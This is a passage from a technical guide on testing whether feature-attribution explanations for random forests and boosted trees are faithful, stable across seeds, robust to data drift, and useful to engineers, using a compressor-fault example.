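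Neither test shows whether an explanation is specific to its model. The freight study deleted each model's top features but didn't check whether those features mattered less to the other models. The other study compared models, but it used small shifts that can leave a tree's prediction unchanged. A better test would take two models, delete each one's top features from both, and check whether each model's performance drops more when it loses its own.

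### Stability across random seeds

Another common test is to retrain the model with different random seeds and compare the feature rankings. In the freight study, the average Jaccard similarity of the top-five lists, over 190 pairs of rankings from 20 retrainings, was 0.80 for the boosted trees, 0.76 for the random forest and 0.38 for a small neural network. Over all 47 features, the tree ensembles' rank correlations averaged 0.76 to 0.79, because the order of the many unimportant features was mostly noise. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports 0.990 for random forests on data from elite football, so stability on one data set does not reliably predict stability on another.

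An explanation can be unstable and still faithful. Suppose two temperature sensors almost always agree. Trained with one random seed, the forest relies mainly on the first sensor, and with another seed it relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking of the features has to change with the forest. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly related, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. They checked the proof by computer. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings.

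One remedy for unstable feature rankings is to average the Shapley values of at least 25 models and report features as tied when the averages can't separate them. For boosted trees, this brings the rate of reversed rankings below 1%. The average can show an engineer which sensors tend to matter, but it doesn't explain a particular alarm, because only one of the models raised it.

High stability isn't evidence of faithfulness either. A program that always listed the features in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable. In Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, on examples that all the models classified correctly, LIME's explanations changed less than Kernel SHAP's when the inputs changed slightly, but LIME had the lower average faithfulness score at every level of model accuracy.

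Two other checks with random seeds are more informative about faithfulness:

- Explain the same prediction from the same frozen forest several times. If the explanation changes, the method is adding noise of its own and needs more samples.
- Scramble what the model has learned, for example by training a forest on shuffled labels, and explain it again. *Evaluating Explainability* notes that an explanation that stays the same after such a change doesn't reflect the model. The three features that the disinformation dashboard highlights would fail this check, because their selection doesn't depend on the trees.

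### Repeating the audit after drift

Drift can change the result of an audit even if the forest stays the same. Suppose high pressure now occurs in 90% of recent readings. For the compressor with high pressure and temperature, fixing the pressure still preserves the "fault" label in 75% of cases. But fixing the temperature now preserves it in 95%, and the average for a random single reading rises from 58% to 72%. "High pressure" is now only slightly better than a random explanation, though it was clearly better before the drift. Fixing both readings still preserves the label every time.

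If only the data have shifted, the developer can repeat just steps 4 and 5. If the forest has changed, the developer needs to repeat the whole audit on its new explanations. To audit an old alarm, the developer should use the forest as it was when the alarm went off and readings that were recent then. Otherwise the test measures how the forest behaves on data it had not yet encountered.

### User studies

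None of these tests shows whether an explanation helps anyone. Fumagalli et al. and Muschalik et al. both call for user studies, which their own experiments don't include. Such a study might measure how quickly engineers find a fault, how well they predict the forest's next label, or how much they trust the explanation. Trust is the least informative of the three, because a false explanation can be convincing.

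A maintenance company could give some engineers the alarm alone and others the alarm with an explanation, then compare repair times and unnecessary repairs. In a simulated exercise, it could also include a few deliberately wrong explanations and see whether the engineers notice.
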